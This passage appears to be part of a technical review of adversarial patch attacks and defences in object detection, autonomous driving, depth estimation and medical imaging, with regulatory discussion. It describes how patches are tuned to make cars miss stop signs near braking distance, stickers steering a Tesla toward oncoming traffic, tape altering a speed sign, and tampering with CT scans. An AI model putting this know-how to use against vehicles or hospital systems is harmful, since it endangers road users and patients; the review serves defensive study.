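Changing the patch lowered accuracy far more than adding noise did. If clean and patched images were equally common, guessing would score 50%, so VGG16 lost more than half its advantage over guessing when the patch was new. Another classifier, AdaBoost, reached 99.3% and 99.0% with VGG16 on seen patches but was among those that lost most on unseen ones. A developer who chose a model by its score on seen patches would have picked the wrong one. Kumar and Agarwal warn that such scores can create a false sense of security.

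Average accuracy also depended on which patch the detector was trained on, ranging from 73% to 86% on the other nine patches with ViT on COCO. This is another reason why the number of patches in a collection is only a rough measure of its value.

The detectors in this study classify whole images. They don't locate the patch, so they couldn't mask it, and the study doesn't test whether an object detector would recover. All ten patches came from the same benchmark, so the unseen ones were new patches more than new methods, and none was adaptive. Kumar and Agarwal showed that patches alone lowered Faster R-CNN's mean AP from 36.88 to 33.62, while patches and noise together lowered it to 20.89. But they give no score for noise alone, so noise may have caused most of the drop.

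### The cost of false alarms

Attacks are rare in ordinary use, so nearly all the images a patch detector processes are clean. Feng and colleagues ran several defences on 6,071 clean images and measured how often each one wrongly flagged an image. SAC flagged 0.4% of them, LGS 5.8% and the certified defence ObjectSeeker 28.2%. The two versions of their own defence, which insert small test patterns into the image and check how the object detector responds, flagged 4.9% and 1.4%.

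Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, like SAC's, can make most alarms false when attacks are rare. If 100 of a million camera frames contained a patch, a defence with that rate would flag about 4,000 clean frames, so even if it found every patch, only one alarm in 41 would be genuine. SAC also achieved its low rate while missing most unfamiliar attacks. A developer can always reduce false alarms by making a defence less sensitive, so a false-alarm rate means little without the share of attacks found.

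The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. If it alerts a guard, the guard wastes time and may start to ignore alerts. If it masks the region automatically, the detector may miss a pedestrian. Masking a section of wall does no harm, so for systems that mask automatically, AP on clean images is a better measure than the number of alarms. In the benchmark, SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard lowered clean-image AP by at most 0.02 points, NutNet by 3.3 and DIFFender by 6.2.

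Those clean scores are for the original versions, and Zheng and colleagues report none for the retrained ones, though retraining could easily have raised the rate of false alarms. Pictures of dogs are labelled as patches in the new training data, so a retrained defence may mask real dogs, or people whose T-shirts have animals printed on them. The benchmark would miss the masking of real dogs because it scores only the detection of people. That error would be unacceptable in a car that has to brake for animals, though perhaps tolerable in a system that counts visitors to a shopping centre.

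## Driving experiments in simulators and with printed patches

A car approaching a stop sign films it many times and only has to recognise it in time to brake. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested five published combinations of attack and object detector. In the strongest, a YOLO v2 detector missed the sign in 71.2% of frames, averaged over nine distance ranges. But in simulated driving at 25 to 35 mph, they reported no case in which an attack made the car cross the stop line.

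That average also overstates the attack's effect. On the same measure, YOLO v2 missed a clean sign in about 66% of frames because it could not detect one more than 20 metres away.

### From a missed detection to a missed stop

Driving software usually plans from tracks, which link detections of an object over time, rather than reacting to single frames. A tracker starts a track once the detector has found an object in several consecutive frames and deletes it only after several consecutive misses. With the settings of Baidu Apollo, an open driving system, four detections in a row start a track and six misses in a row end it.

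LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, can also help by confirming that a pedestrian is there even if the camera misses them, though it is less useful for reading signs. Wang and colleagues expect such cross-checks between sensors to make attacks harder but not impossible, though they did not test these checks.

They printed the attacked signs, filmed them from a passing car's viewpoint at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector missed them in each distance range. They then ran a simulated car with a tracker, planner and brakes, and randomly deleted its stop-sign detections at the measured rates. They found that the attacks failed because the tracker had always picked up the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance.

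### How many misses matter at 35 mph

A car at 35 mph covers 15.6 metres per second, or 0.78 metres per frame if its camera takes 20 frames a second. Its stopping distance is

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is its speed and $a$ its deceleration. Hard braking at 6.0 m/s² takes 20.4 metres, so the car needs a track of the sign before it gets that close. (This assumes that the brakes act at once and that the sign stands at the stop line.)

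The table applies Apollo's rule to the miss rates that Wang and colleagues measured for YOLOv5. "Original patch" is a published attack called FTE, and "SysAdv patch" is their improved version of it. The last row is calculated from these rates on the assumption that frames are independent.

| Distance from the sign | Frames | Clean sign missed | Original patch | SysAdv patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
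| 40–35 m | 6 | 74.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 35–30 m | 6 | 47.7% | 96.1% | 100% |
| 30–25 m | 6 | 10.6% | 51.6% | 99.7% |
| 25–20.4 m | 6 | 1.3% | 11.8% | 93.4% |
| Chance of a track in time | | over 99% | about 83% | under 0.01% |

The original patch works well at a distance, but the detector recovers just before the car has to brake. Once a track exists, the attacker needs the detector to miss six frames in a row, which takes 0.3 seconds, during which the car travels 4.7 metres. At a miss rate of 11.8%, the chance that the detector misses any given six frames in a row is about three in a million.

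A late track still reduces the harm. If the track started 15 metres from the line, the car would cross it at about 18 mph instead of 35 mph.

SysAdv optimises the patch for distances between the minimum braking distance and the furthest point at which the detector can detect the sign. It also gives more weight to small images of the sign, because the sign appears small for most of the car's approach. On YOLOv5, these changes raised the average miss rate from 41.0% to 62.3%, but at 35 mph the share of runs in which the car crossed the line rose from 0% to 100%. Across all the detectors and speeds tested, that share rose by about 70 percentage points on average.

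Whether the original attacks failed also depended on the car's settings. When Wang and colleagues limited braking to a gentler 3.4 m/s², the original patch caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker and 50% with the tracker from Autoware, another driving system. The formula gives such a car a stopping distance of 36 metres, which would imply even more violations, so the example is only a rough guide to the simulation.

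The failure did not extend to pedestrians either. A published T-shirt attack led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs, and the SysAdv version did so in about 82%.

Both the example and the simulation treat misses as independent, but real misses may cluster, because neighbouring frames show the same patch from nearly the same angle in the same light. A detector that misses half the frames in one unbroken stretch is far more dangerous than one that misses every other frame. AP does not distinguish between the two, so it is a poor guide to whether a car with a hardened detector would stop. Wang and colleagues did not test any defences.

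### A defence trained only on clean images

*AdROD* tested defences in simulated driving, on images and on printed patches. It proposes a defence of the same name and uses adversarial training as a baseline, so its developers had little reason to make adversarial training perform as well as it could.

AdROD varies the object detector while the car is driving, so that an attacker cannot know which version a patch will face. A HyperNetwork, a network that produces weights for another network, turns random numbers into small changes to an existing detector. For a layer with weights $\Theta$, the new weights are

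$$\Theta'=\Theta+BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices produced from the random numbers. Generating these instead of the full weights reduces the HyperNetwork from 635 million parameters to about 10 million.

The same random numbers also determine how the software shuffles the pixels within each 4-by-4 block of the image. Each generated detector learns to detect objects in images shuffled in its own way. Training uses clean COCO photographs and penalises similarity between the detectors' weights.

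In one test the developers pooled ten detectors and kept anything that any of them found. Without varying the weights or shuffling, a SysAdv patch succeeded in 70.5% of images. Varying only the weights reduced this to 61.3%, shuffling alone to 49.8%, and both together to 19.5%.

Keeping every detection also produces many false alarms, so the defence has two modes that are more selective. AdROD-I runs all ten detectors on every frame and keeps confident detections, plus a few uncertain ones on which the detectors disagree most, because a patch tends to fool only some of them. AdROD-II runs the ordinary detector alone until a tracked object vanishes abruptly for three frames, then starts the others. AdROD-I takes about 13 times as much computing time as the ordinary detector, while AdROD-II adds only 3% when nothing is wrong.

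### Comparison with adversarial training

The developers trained one baseline on solid patches attached to stop signs and another on solid patches attached to people. They give no further details of this training, such as how many patches they used or whether they kept updating them. PBCAT's training, by comparison, covered all 80 COCO classes.

The table shows the share of images in which the attack succeeded, meaning that the YOLOv5 detector missed the object, misclassified it or drew its bounding box badly. These attacks come from the study's weak attacker, who optimises patches against the undefended detector.

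| Object | Patch | No defence | Trained on stop-sign patches | AdROD-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | RP2 | 70.1% | 15.3% | 18.0% |
| Stop sign | FTE | 85.1% | 18.7% | 21.8% |
| Stop sign | SysAdv | 72.8% | 19.0% | 19.5% |
| Stop sign | SysAdv, smooth | 37.5% | 9.3% | 15.3% |
| Person | Rectangular | 68.5% | 67.6% | 17.2% |
| Person | Square | 58.7% | 64.6% | 8.8% |
| Traffic light | Flush | 44.3% | 23.4% | 9.6% |
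| Traffic light | Wide | 72.9% | 48.3% | 20.2% |
| Car | Fixed position | 91.3% | 61.4% | 24.7% |
| Car | Free position | 86.8% | 50.4% | 28.8% |

Adversarial training did slightly better than AdROD-I on the class it had trained on. It stopped about three-quarters of the successful attacks on stop signs, a third to a half of those on traffic lights and cars, and almost none of those on people. Some protection carried over to other classes, but unpredictably. On clean images, the two methods had almost equal AP50 scores of 53.9 and 54.1, compared with 56.2 for the undefended detector.

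The developers also covered stop signs with semi-transparent patterns, an attack new to detectors trained on solid patches. AdROD outperformed both adversarially trained baselines up to an opacity of 30%. Above that, the pattern distorted the sign so much that every detector performed worse. The baseline trained on people did noticeably worse than the one trained on stop signs.

These results show that adversarial training on patches for one class is a poor general defence. They are much weaker evidence about broader training, because no baseline combined several classes or several kinds of attack. The comparison also favours AdROD. Its training used no attacks, but its developers studied how its main settings affected its resistance to SysAdv patches on stop signs, and the final results include the same attack.

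### When the attacker knows about AdROD

The study's strong attacker knows everything about AdROD except the random numbers in use. This attacker generates a few detectors and optimises one patch against all of them. The highest success rate was 25.7%, compared with 19.5% for the weak attacker. Another version of the attack was also meant to make the detectors agree, so that AdROD-I would not detect any disagreement, but it was less successful.

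These figures are encouraging but may understate the risk. A patch optimised against ten generated detectors succeeded less often than one optimised against two, and attackers with full knowledge of the system did not consistently do better. The developers explain that it is harder for one patch to fool more detectors at once. But a search that stopped too early or settled on a poor pattern would produce the same result. Patches from the ten-detector search were weak even against the undefended detector, succeeding 22% to 33% of the time depending on what the attacker knew, compared with 72.8% for the ordinary patch.

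The adversarially trained baselines faced only the weak attacker, so the stop-sign baseline's 19.0% under SysAdv is a transfer result. Gittings and colleagues found that this kind of protection could almost disappear once the attacker adapted.

### Printed signs and simulated stops

For an outdoor test, the developers fixed a printed SysAdv patch to a stop sign and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres. The undefended detector's results varied greatly with distance:

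| Distance | Attack success, no defence |
|---|---|
| 20–12 m | Ineffective |
| 12–8 m | 78% |
| 8–4 m | 100% |
| 4–1 m | 46% |

AdROD-I lowered the average attack success rate to 2.5% and AdROD-II to 5.8%. The detector trained on stop-sign patches performed about as well, while the one trained on patches for people did much worse. At 35 mph, however, the car has to start braking 20 metres away, so this patch would take effect too late to prevent a timely stop even without a defence.

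AdROD did less well in a vehicle-security challenge run by a third party. The organisers filmed two printed patches from a car travelling at 20 km/h, using a wide-angle camera that made the sign look smaller. The patches succeeded in 72% and 76% of frames against the undefended detector, 22% and 31% against AdROD-I, and about 34% against AdROD-II. A change of camera and setting can therefore greatly affect even a defence that never trained on a particular patch. The developers report no results for an adversarially trained detector in this test.

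They also ran stop-sign tests in OpenCDA, driving software connected to the CARLA simulator. The simulated car began to stop after detecting the sign in at least three frames within a short window, two of them consecutive. It approached at 20 to 40 km/h, and the top of that range was about the lowest speed that Wang and colleagues used.

The undefended car missed more stops as its speed rose. At 40 km/h it missed more than half, even when the patch was weakened slightly by matching its brightness more closely to the surroundings. With the standard patch, neither version of AdROD missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h AdROD-I still missed none, but AdROD-II occasionally missed one, because its extra detectors start only after it has tracked the sign and then lost it. AdROD-II missed more stops at that speed when it processed 5 to 10 images per second instead of 20.

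These runs did not include the adversarially trained baselines, and the developers do not describe optimising a patch against AdROD for the runs. The results are therefore evidence that AdROD can prevent missed stops under a transfer attack, but not that it does so better than adversarial training.

### Adversarial training for depth estimation

Some driving systems use a single camera image to estimate how far away everything in view is. An attacker can put a pattern on a car to make it seem further away. *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence that doesn't need measured distances as labels.

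The training software pastes a picture of a car into two neighbouring views of a street and attacks the car in one of them. The model estimates depth from the attacked view, and the software uses that estimate to rebuild the clean version of the view from its neighbour. If the depth is wrong, the rebuilt car looks distorted, and training reduces this distortion. The attack may change up to a tenth of the car's pixels by any amount, which is closer to a printed patch than a faint change to every pixel would be.

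Cheng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, tested the method on a wider range of attacks. They optimised these attacks directly against each model, so the tests are adaptive. The table shows the average depth error, in metres, that each attack caused in the Monodepth2 model. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

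| Attack on the car | No adversarial training | Trained on a tenth of pixels | Trained on changes of up to 0.1 to every pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of pixels, any amount | 6.08 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| A third of pixels, any amount | 9.99 | 0.52 | 4.32 |
| Every pixel, up to 0.1 | 11.68 | 1.53 | 1.38 |
| Every pixel, up to 0.2 | 17.10 | 3.46 | 3.81 |
| Patch over a tenth of the car | 2.71 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

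Training on attacks that changed a tenth of the pixels worked well against attacks not used in training, including the patch and the global changes, and barely raised the average error on clean images, from 2.13 to 2.16 metres. The defence generalised much better than most hardened object detectors have under adaptive attack. One likely reason is that the training attack had no limit on intensity, unlike the training patches in PBCAT. The task may also be more forgiving, because a distance estimate can be only slightly wrong, whereas an object detector can miss a box entirely.

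The models did less well on objects that had not appeared in training. All the attacks here changed a tenth of the pixels.

| Object | In training? | Error before | Error after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black SUV | Yes | 6.08 m | 0.25 m | 96% |
| Blue saloon | No | 4.26 m | 0.65 m | 85% |
| Grey SUV | No | 6.38 m | 1.57 m | 75% |
| White saloon | No | 4.26 m | 1.41 m | 67% |
| Traffic barrier | No | 4.48 m | 1.62 m | 64% |

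Changing the object weakened the protection, as it did with the stop-sign baseline, but here much of it remained. A developer could probably preserve more of it by training on more objects.

The direct attacks may not have been as strong as possible. A transfer attack from another hardened model caused an error of 0.29 metres, compared with 0.25 metres for the attack optimised on the model itself. The difference is small, but a transfer attack that beats a direct one can be a sign of gradient masking.

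The researchers also filmed a moving car with a printed patch on its rear. The patch left a hole in the original model's depth map but not in the hardened model's. The researchers reported no error rates for this test and did not connect either model to a car's brakes.

### End-to-end driving and LiDAR

End-to-end driving systems learn perception, prediction and planning together. In *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe their method as the first adversarial training for such systems. It adds noise to the input of every module, including those that track objects, predict their motion and plan the route. The noise maximises the system's combined loss, and the method adjusts how much each module counts during training.

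On recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues report gains of 5 to 10 percentage points over other forms of adversarial training. In CARLA, the trained system also performed better under natural image corruption, which differs from optimised noise. But their attacks change the whole camera image or signals inside the software. An attacker with a printed patch can do neither, so the results don't show whether the training would help against patches.

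*CAT* (2023) uses "adversarial training" to mean training a driving policy on traffic scenes in which other vehicles behave dangerously. It reports safer driving in simulation, but it does not alter the camera images, so its results are not evidence about patches. It also leaves out dangerous behaviour by pedestrians and cyclists.

Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have studied adversarial training considerably more for three-dimensional object detection, for which cars often use LiDAR, than for end-to-end systems. Attackers target LiDAR by other means, such as false laser returns or objects with misleading shapes, so success against printed patches is no reason to expect protection for LiDAR. A LiDAR defence would need its own tests on false returns and shapes left out of training.

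### What a simulator or a printed patch can test

Two studies that use the same simulator may test quite different things. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes AdvAD, an attack that optimises one patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, and tests it on a third detector, SSD. On COCO images, SSD's mean AP was 56.9 with a plain grey square, 37.5 with the older AdvPatch and 32.1 with AdvAD. Researchers now commonly test transfer by optimising a patch on some detectors and holding back another with a different design.

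Zhu and colleagues also rendered the patch on trucks in CARLA and photographed printed copies, but they present those results as example images instead of success rates. In CARLA, the detector processed pictures from several viewpoints but did not control a car, so the test cannot show whether a car would have hit the truck. The researchers did not test any hardened detectors.

*AD²* (2026) ran a closed-loop test, in which the car's actions change what its camera records next. It measured how attacks affected the driving scores of two end-to-end systems. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. It captures harm that AP misses, such as when a car detects every pedestrian but stops in the road for no reason. The researchers used simulation because covering many scenarios with a real vehicle would be expensive.

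In a simulator, researchers can repeat the same approach at different speeds and count missed stops without endangering anyone, but the simulator may render colour, glare and camera noise wrongly. Tests with printed patches include those effects, but most cover a few patterns in a few places. Zheng and colleagues, for example, photographed 540 frames. Wang and colleagues combined the two methods by using miss rates from printed signs in a simulator. This gave realistic averages for each distance but lost the order in which the misses occurred.

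For adversarially trained object detectors, the order of detections and misses during an approach is unknown. The stop-sign baseline in *AdROD* failed on 19% of photographs under the SysAdv attack, but these were separate photographs rather than successive frames from an approach. If the misses were spread evenly through an approach, Apollo's tracker would rarely lose the sign, but a run of misses just before the braking point could make the car drive past the sign without stopping.

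## Tests of production vehicles and the safety rules they meet

Published patch attacks mostly fail on cars that people can buy. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the security conference NDSS 2025, Wang and colleagues tested a range of these attacks on commercial traffic-sign recognition. They call their study the first large-scale measurement of its kind. The attacks succeeded in only 2 of 30 combinations of vehicle, sign and attack (6.7%), though they could reach 100% success against certain functions.

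These were transfer attacks, which nobody had optimised against the software in the cars. The low success rate is therefore weak evidence of how often a patch would work if an attacker found a way to tune it on the car itself.

### Cars that keep a sign in memory

Wang and colleagues think a major reason for the failures may be a design they call spatial memorisation, which they found in three of four cars. Once such a car recognises a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has driven past, even if the camera stops detecting the sign. Baidu Apollo's tracker, by contrast, drops a sign after six misses in a row.

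Memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to create a false one. Suppose the camera records 24 frames on the way to a stop sign, a patch hides the sign in 90% of them, and a single detection is enough to store it. If the frames are independent, the patch hides the sign for the whole approach with probability

$$0.9^{24}\approx 0.08$$

Suppose another patch creates a false sign in only 10% of frames. The chance that the car stores the false sign at least once is $1-0.9^{24}$, or about 92%. The first patch has a far higher per-frame success rate, but the second is much more likely to affect the car.

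The rule for storing a sign also affects whether a vehicle registers it in time. In the simulated stop-sign runs at 35 mph with the SysAdv patch, Apollo's tracker, which needs four detections in a row, had less than a 0.01% chance of picking up the sign in time. With the same miss rates, a system that stored the sign after one detection would have a chance of about 35%. Real misses probably cluster, so both figures are rough. Adversarial training that restored even occasional detections could raise that chance further. But a system that stored a sign after one detection would also store more false alarms, so manufacturers have a reason to require more than one.

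Wang and colleagues designed new measures of attack success that account for memory and used them to re-examine earlier attacks. Some of their results contradict claims in the original studies.

### Earlier attacks on commercial cars

Attacks in older tests were more successful. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed speed-limit signs, with changes a person would hardly notice, consistently fooled one commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. The researchers had no access to the car's model and claimed the first successful physical attack of this kind on a commercial classification system.

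In the same year, Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reported attacks on a Tesla Model S running software from 2018. The team first exploited a security flaw to get full control of the driving computer. They could then feed their own images to its neural networks and read the outputs, though the networks remained a black box.

One target was the automatic wipers, which a network switches on when it classifies the windscreen as wet from a camera image. Each query took at least a second, too slow for methods that estimate gradients from thousands of queries. The team instead used particle swarm optimisation, which keeps a group of candidate patterns (here 50) and moves each towards the best found so far. The network's rain score rose from 0.0113 to 0.8204 on an image that looked almost unchanged. To repeat the attack outside the software,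 the team put a television screen in front of the car and optimised the displayed pattern using the car's own responses. Random black and white dots hardly worked, but a pattern resembling water or stone started the wipers.

The lane tests are closer to what an attacker might do on a road. To make the car miss a lane line, the team had to surround the line with patches so conspicuous that they thought a driver would notice. Making the car detect a lane that wasn't there was much easier. A few small stickers on the ground at a junction led the car towards the oncoming lane while it was steering itself. Creating a false object was again easier than hiding a real one, although this test involved lanes rather than signs.

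Tesla replied that a driver can override the system at any time and should always be ready to do so. It also dismissed the wiper test, saying that drivers don't encounter television screens in front of their windscreens.

McAfee, a computer-security company, tested two 2016 Teslas with a camera system from the supplier Mobileye. Its researchers designed stickers to fool their own sign classifier and found that the stickers also fooled the cars. They then removed stickers until only a strip of black tape about two inches long remained, extending the middle bar of the "3" on a 35 mph sign. The car displayed 85 mph. When the driver double-tapped the lever to engage cruise control, the car began to accelerate, and the testers braked well before it reached 85 mph.

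The affected cameras were already an older generation when *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020) reported the test for Bloomberg in February 2020. McAfee also tried a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera and couldn't fool it, but described that testing as very limited. CDRinfo's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Car Into Speeding* reports that Mobileye did not count the altered sign as an adversarial attack, objecting that it could confuse a human eye. The tape is not an adversarial patch in the strict sense either, because nobody optimised its pixels, and it would cause the same error if it had got there by accident.

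Cars may have become more robust between 2019 and 2024, but comparing these tests with the NDSS study doesn't establish that, because the tests used different cars, signs and attacks. The early papers also reported successes on one or two models, whereas Wang and colleagues counted failures across several.

### What outsiders can tell about the training

No car manufacturer or camera supplier appears to have said publicly that it uses adversarial training on the detectors in production cars. Mobileye told McAfee that recent versions of its camera dealt with the altered signs, but McAfee does not say how in its account. The change could have been adversarial training, more photographs of damaged signs, a better camera or a check against a map.

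Researchers at Tencent Keen Security Lab had the same problem, even with control of the car's computer. They could only guess why Tesla's lane detection was hard to disable, and suspected it was because the training data included many broken and partly covered lane lines. That explanation is reasonable, but it would describe ordinary training on difficult examples, not training on generated attacks.

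When a patch fails on a car, several explanations fit:

- the patch was optimised on a model too different from the one in the car;
- the camera's resolution, lens or image processing destroyed the pattern;
- the detector missed the sign in many frames, but memory filled the gaps;
- the car took the speed limit from a map;
- the detector resists patches, perhaps because of adversarial training.

Outsiders can rule out some explanations for how a production car responds to an attack. To test whether the car remembers signs, they can let it recognise one, cover the sign and watch whether the dashboard still shows it. They can also use a plain sticker the same size as the adversarial one to see how much of the effect comes from covering part of the sign. Repeating a test after a software update can reveal that something changed. These tests can't show whether a detector was made more robust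 by adversarial training or by another method, because both can produce the same behaviour on the road.

A successful attack is much easier to interpret than a failed one, which shows only that one pattern did not work under the conditions tested. If the tape makes a car accelerate, that version of the car has the weakness, whatever its training.

Keeping the model secret also protects it less than it may seem. Tencent Keen Security Lab needed the security flaw to study its own car, but noted that the wiper and lane attacks did not require breaking into the target car. An attacker could in principle buy a car, tune a patch on it and use the patch against other cars with the same software. Even without a break-in, a dashboard that displays recognised signs gives the attacker some feedback, though far less than a score would. This attacker falls somewhere between the transfer and adaptive attackers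 in the laboratory studies, and no published test of a production car appears to have covered that whole range.

### The incident record

As of October 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a malicious adversarial patch attack on a vehicle on a public road. The closest thing to a manufacturer's statement on this dates from 2019, when Tesla replied to Tencent Keen Security Lab that it had "never seen a single customer ever affected" by the research in the lab's report, but did not describe how it had checked.

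An attack could easily go unrecognised. A car that misses a stop sign because of a patch behaves like a car that misses one because of low sun, and drivers usually correct such errors before they cause a crash. To confirm an attack after a crash, investigators would need the camera images, someone who recognised the pattern, and preferably the patch itself, which the attacker may have removed.

If 50 attacks had taken place and investigators had a 1% chance of confirming each one, the chance of no confirmed case would be $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. With no confirmed cases, the record would look the same as if nobody had attempted an attack.

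Attackers may not have tried. McAfee called its work "highly academic", and someone who wants to cause a crash can remove a stop sign without knowing anything about machine learning. Low interest from attackers is a reason to expect few incidents, but not evidence that the detectors would withstand an attack. That interest could grow, for instance if someone publishes a pattern that anyone can print and that works on a popular car.

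### What the rules require

Three documents deal with parts of the problem, and each approaches it from a different direction.

| Document | Status | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding where countries apply it | Attacks on vehicles |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Safety of AI systems in road vehicles |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard | Hazards from a function's limits, without a fault or an attacker |

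*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval, the permission a manufacturer needs to sell a model of vehicle. According to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new types in Great Britain since June 2026. The manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for how it manages cybersecurity. For each vehicle type, it must then carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, add proportionate protections and test that they work. The approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, also tests a vehicle, focusing on the risks the assessment rated as high.

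After approval, the manufacturer must report at least once a year what its monitoring has found, including new attacks, and confirm that its protections are still effective. Vehicles must also support forensic analysis of attempted attacks. That could eventually improve the incident record, although the yearly reports go to the authority, not the public.

It is less clear whether a printed patch is a cyber threat under the regulation. UNECE defines a threat broadly, as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may result in harm. The threats listed in its annex are mostly attacks on servers, communications, updates and stored data. One entry mentions interference with sensors, but under the heading of connectivity. However, manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", and published demonstrations on commercial cars make it hard to call patches irrelevant. A manufacturer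 could still rate the risk as low, and would then have a lighter duty to protect against it.

The regulation leaves authorities to decide on their own methods and minimum performance levels rather than setting a pass mark for detectors. Authorities must share these methods and levels with one another before granting their first approval. Only vehicle manufacturers, not camera suppliers, can obtain this approval, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, and they must pass security requirements on to suppliers whose parts could introduce a risk. A manufacturer that buys its sign recognition may therefore have to ask the supplier for evidence about a model that it can't inspect either.

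ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers safety-related AI in mass-produced road vehicles. It describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to build "a convincing safety assurance claim for the absence of unreasonable risk", a structured argument in which evidence supports each statement about the system. The headings of ISO's August 2024 draft include categories of evidence, the role of quantitative targets, and regular re-evaluation of the argument while vehicles are in use. They also list "robust learning" among the safety measures for training, in an informative annex, which contains guidance rather than requirements.

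ISO 21448 covers systems that cause hazards even when they work as designed, such as a camera that misreads a sign in low sun. Developers look for conditions that trigger these errors, reduce the risk from known conditions, and gather evidence that unknown ones are rare enough. The standard leaves cybersecurity threats to other rules. This division can be awkward because the same strip of tape on a speed sign falls under ISO 21448 if it is a repair or random damage, but under Regulation 155 if someone put it there to make cars speed.

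### Whether a fixed patch score could count as evidence

Nothing in the main requirements of Regulation 155 would stop a manufacturer from testing its hardened sign detector on 1,000 stored patches and submitting the score. There are good reasons to accept such a test. The regulation requires tests of whether protections work, and a test on stored patches is cheap and repeatable. An authority can rerun it, compare two versions of the software and notice if an update has made the detector worse. Checking updates is valuable because Bayer and colleagues found that retraining on the newest patches could weaken resistance to older ones. A low score would also be useful, since a detector that fails against known patches clearly needs more protection. Crash tests use a fixed set of conditions too, and few people consider them useless for that reason.

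The comparison with crash tests fails because an attacker, unlike a wall, can study the detector and choose a pattern that is missing from the test set. Lee and colleagues did this when they attacked their hardened detector again and removed most of its protection. A manufacturer that knew the test patches could also train on them and get an excellent score, even without meaning to cheat.

The score also becomes less informative as new attacks appear. UNECE requires manufacturers to assess whether their protections remain effective "in the light of new cyber threats", and a score on patches from 2024 cannot show that a detector resists a method invented in 2026. The score measures only the detector, and a vehicle that remembers detections may perform differently. Its memory may let it recognise every stop sign in time despite a mediocre detector, but may also make it store a false speed limit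 when a good detector misreads a single frame.

The score should count as evidence that this version of the detector still resists these known patches, but not as proof that the vehicle is protected against patches in general. To test the broader claim, an authority could keep part of the test set secret and replace it regularly, and have the technical service optimise new patches with full access to the model. It could then drive the finished car past the strongest patches at several speeds. The manufacturer would have to give the testers access to its model, but Regulation 155 already requires it to supply enough information for proper checks, in confidence where the information is a trade secret.

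## Studies in medical imaging

An attacker who wants to fool a hospital's diagnostic software usually has to alter the digital file after the scanner has created it. Printed patches, such as a sticker put on a road sign to fool a car, matter little here because a scanner records the inside of the body and staff control what goes into it. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, add that a sticker-like patch on a medical image is often easy to spot.

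Most medical studies test image classifiers with bounded global perturbations. They are useful evidence on whether adversarial training protects against attacks not used in training, but weak evidence about adversarial patches.

### Who might alter a scan

In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), Finlayson and colleagues argued that people in American healthcare have a financial motive to carry out such attacks. Insurers pay according to diagnoses and procedures, and some use software to check claims, so a clinic could alter an image to get a treatment approved. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2021), Han, Nebelung and colleagues added that a drug company could alter follow-up scans to make its product look more effective. In both examples, the attackers would be insiders who already have the files.

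Outsiders may also gain access to medical scans. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues intercepted and altered CT scans in a working hospital network during a covert penetration test (a simulated break-in). They used an image generator to add or remove signs of lung cancer, and the altered scans fooled three radiologists and a diagnostic model. Even when the radiologists knew about the tampering, they misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added cancers and 87% of those with cancers removed, according to *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021).

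An ordinary adversarial perturbation is faint and leaves the tumour visible, so a developer can train a model to give the correct diagnosis despite it. If an attacker erases the tumour, the image no longer contains the evidence for that diagnosis, and adversarial training can't restore it. A digital signature, a code that stops matching if anyone changes the file, could reveal both kinds of alteration, unless the attacker changes the image before the scanner or hospital signs it.

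Diagnostic software can also fail without an attack when it is used at another hospital with different scanners, settings or patients. These differences may affect every image, but nobody chose them to cause errors. A model that works well at a new hospital may still fail under attack, and the reverse is also possible.

### Separate normalisation for clean and attacked X-rays

Han and colleagues wanted to avoid the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training often causes. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values according to their average and spread. Clean and attacked images can have different averages and spreads, so Han and colleagues gave each type its own set of these layers. The rest of the network was the same for both:

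$$\min_{\theta,\gamma,\gamma'}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,\gamma;x,y)+\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\gamma';x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Here $\gamma$ denotes the normalisation settings for clean images, $\gamma'$ the settings for attacked images, and $\theta$ the shared weights. The first term trains the network on the clean image and the second trains it on the attacked version.

The largest experiment used 191,027 chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. The training attack was ten-step PGD, with a limit of 0.005 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Han and colleagues also trained models on 3,081 images from knee MRI scans and 6,691 small images cut from lung CT scans.

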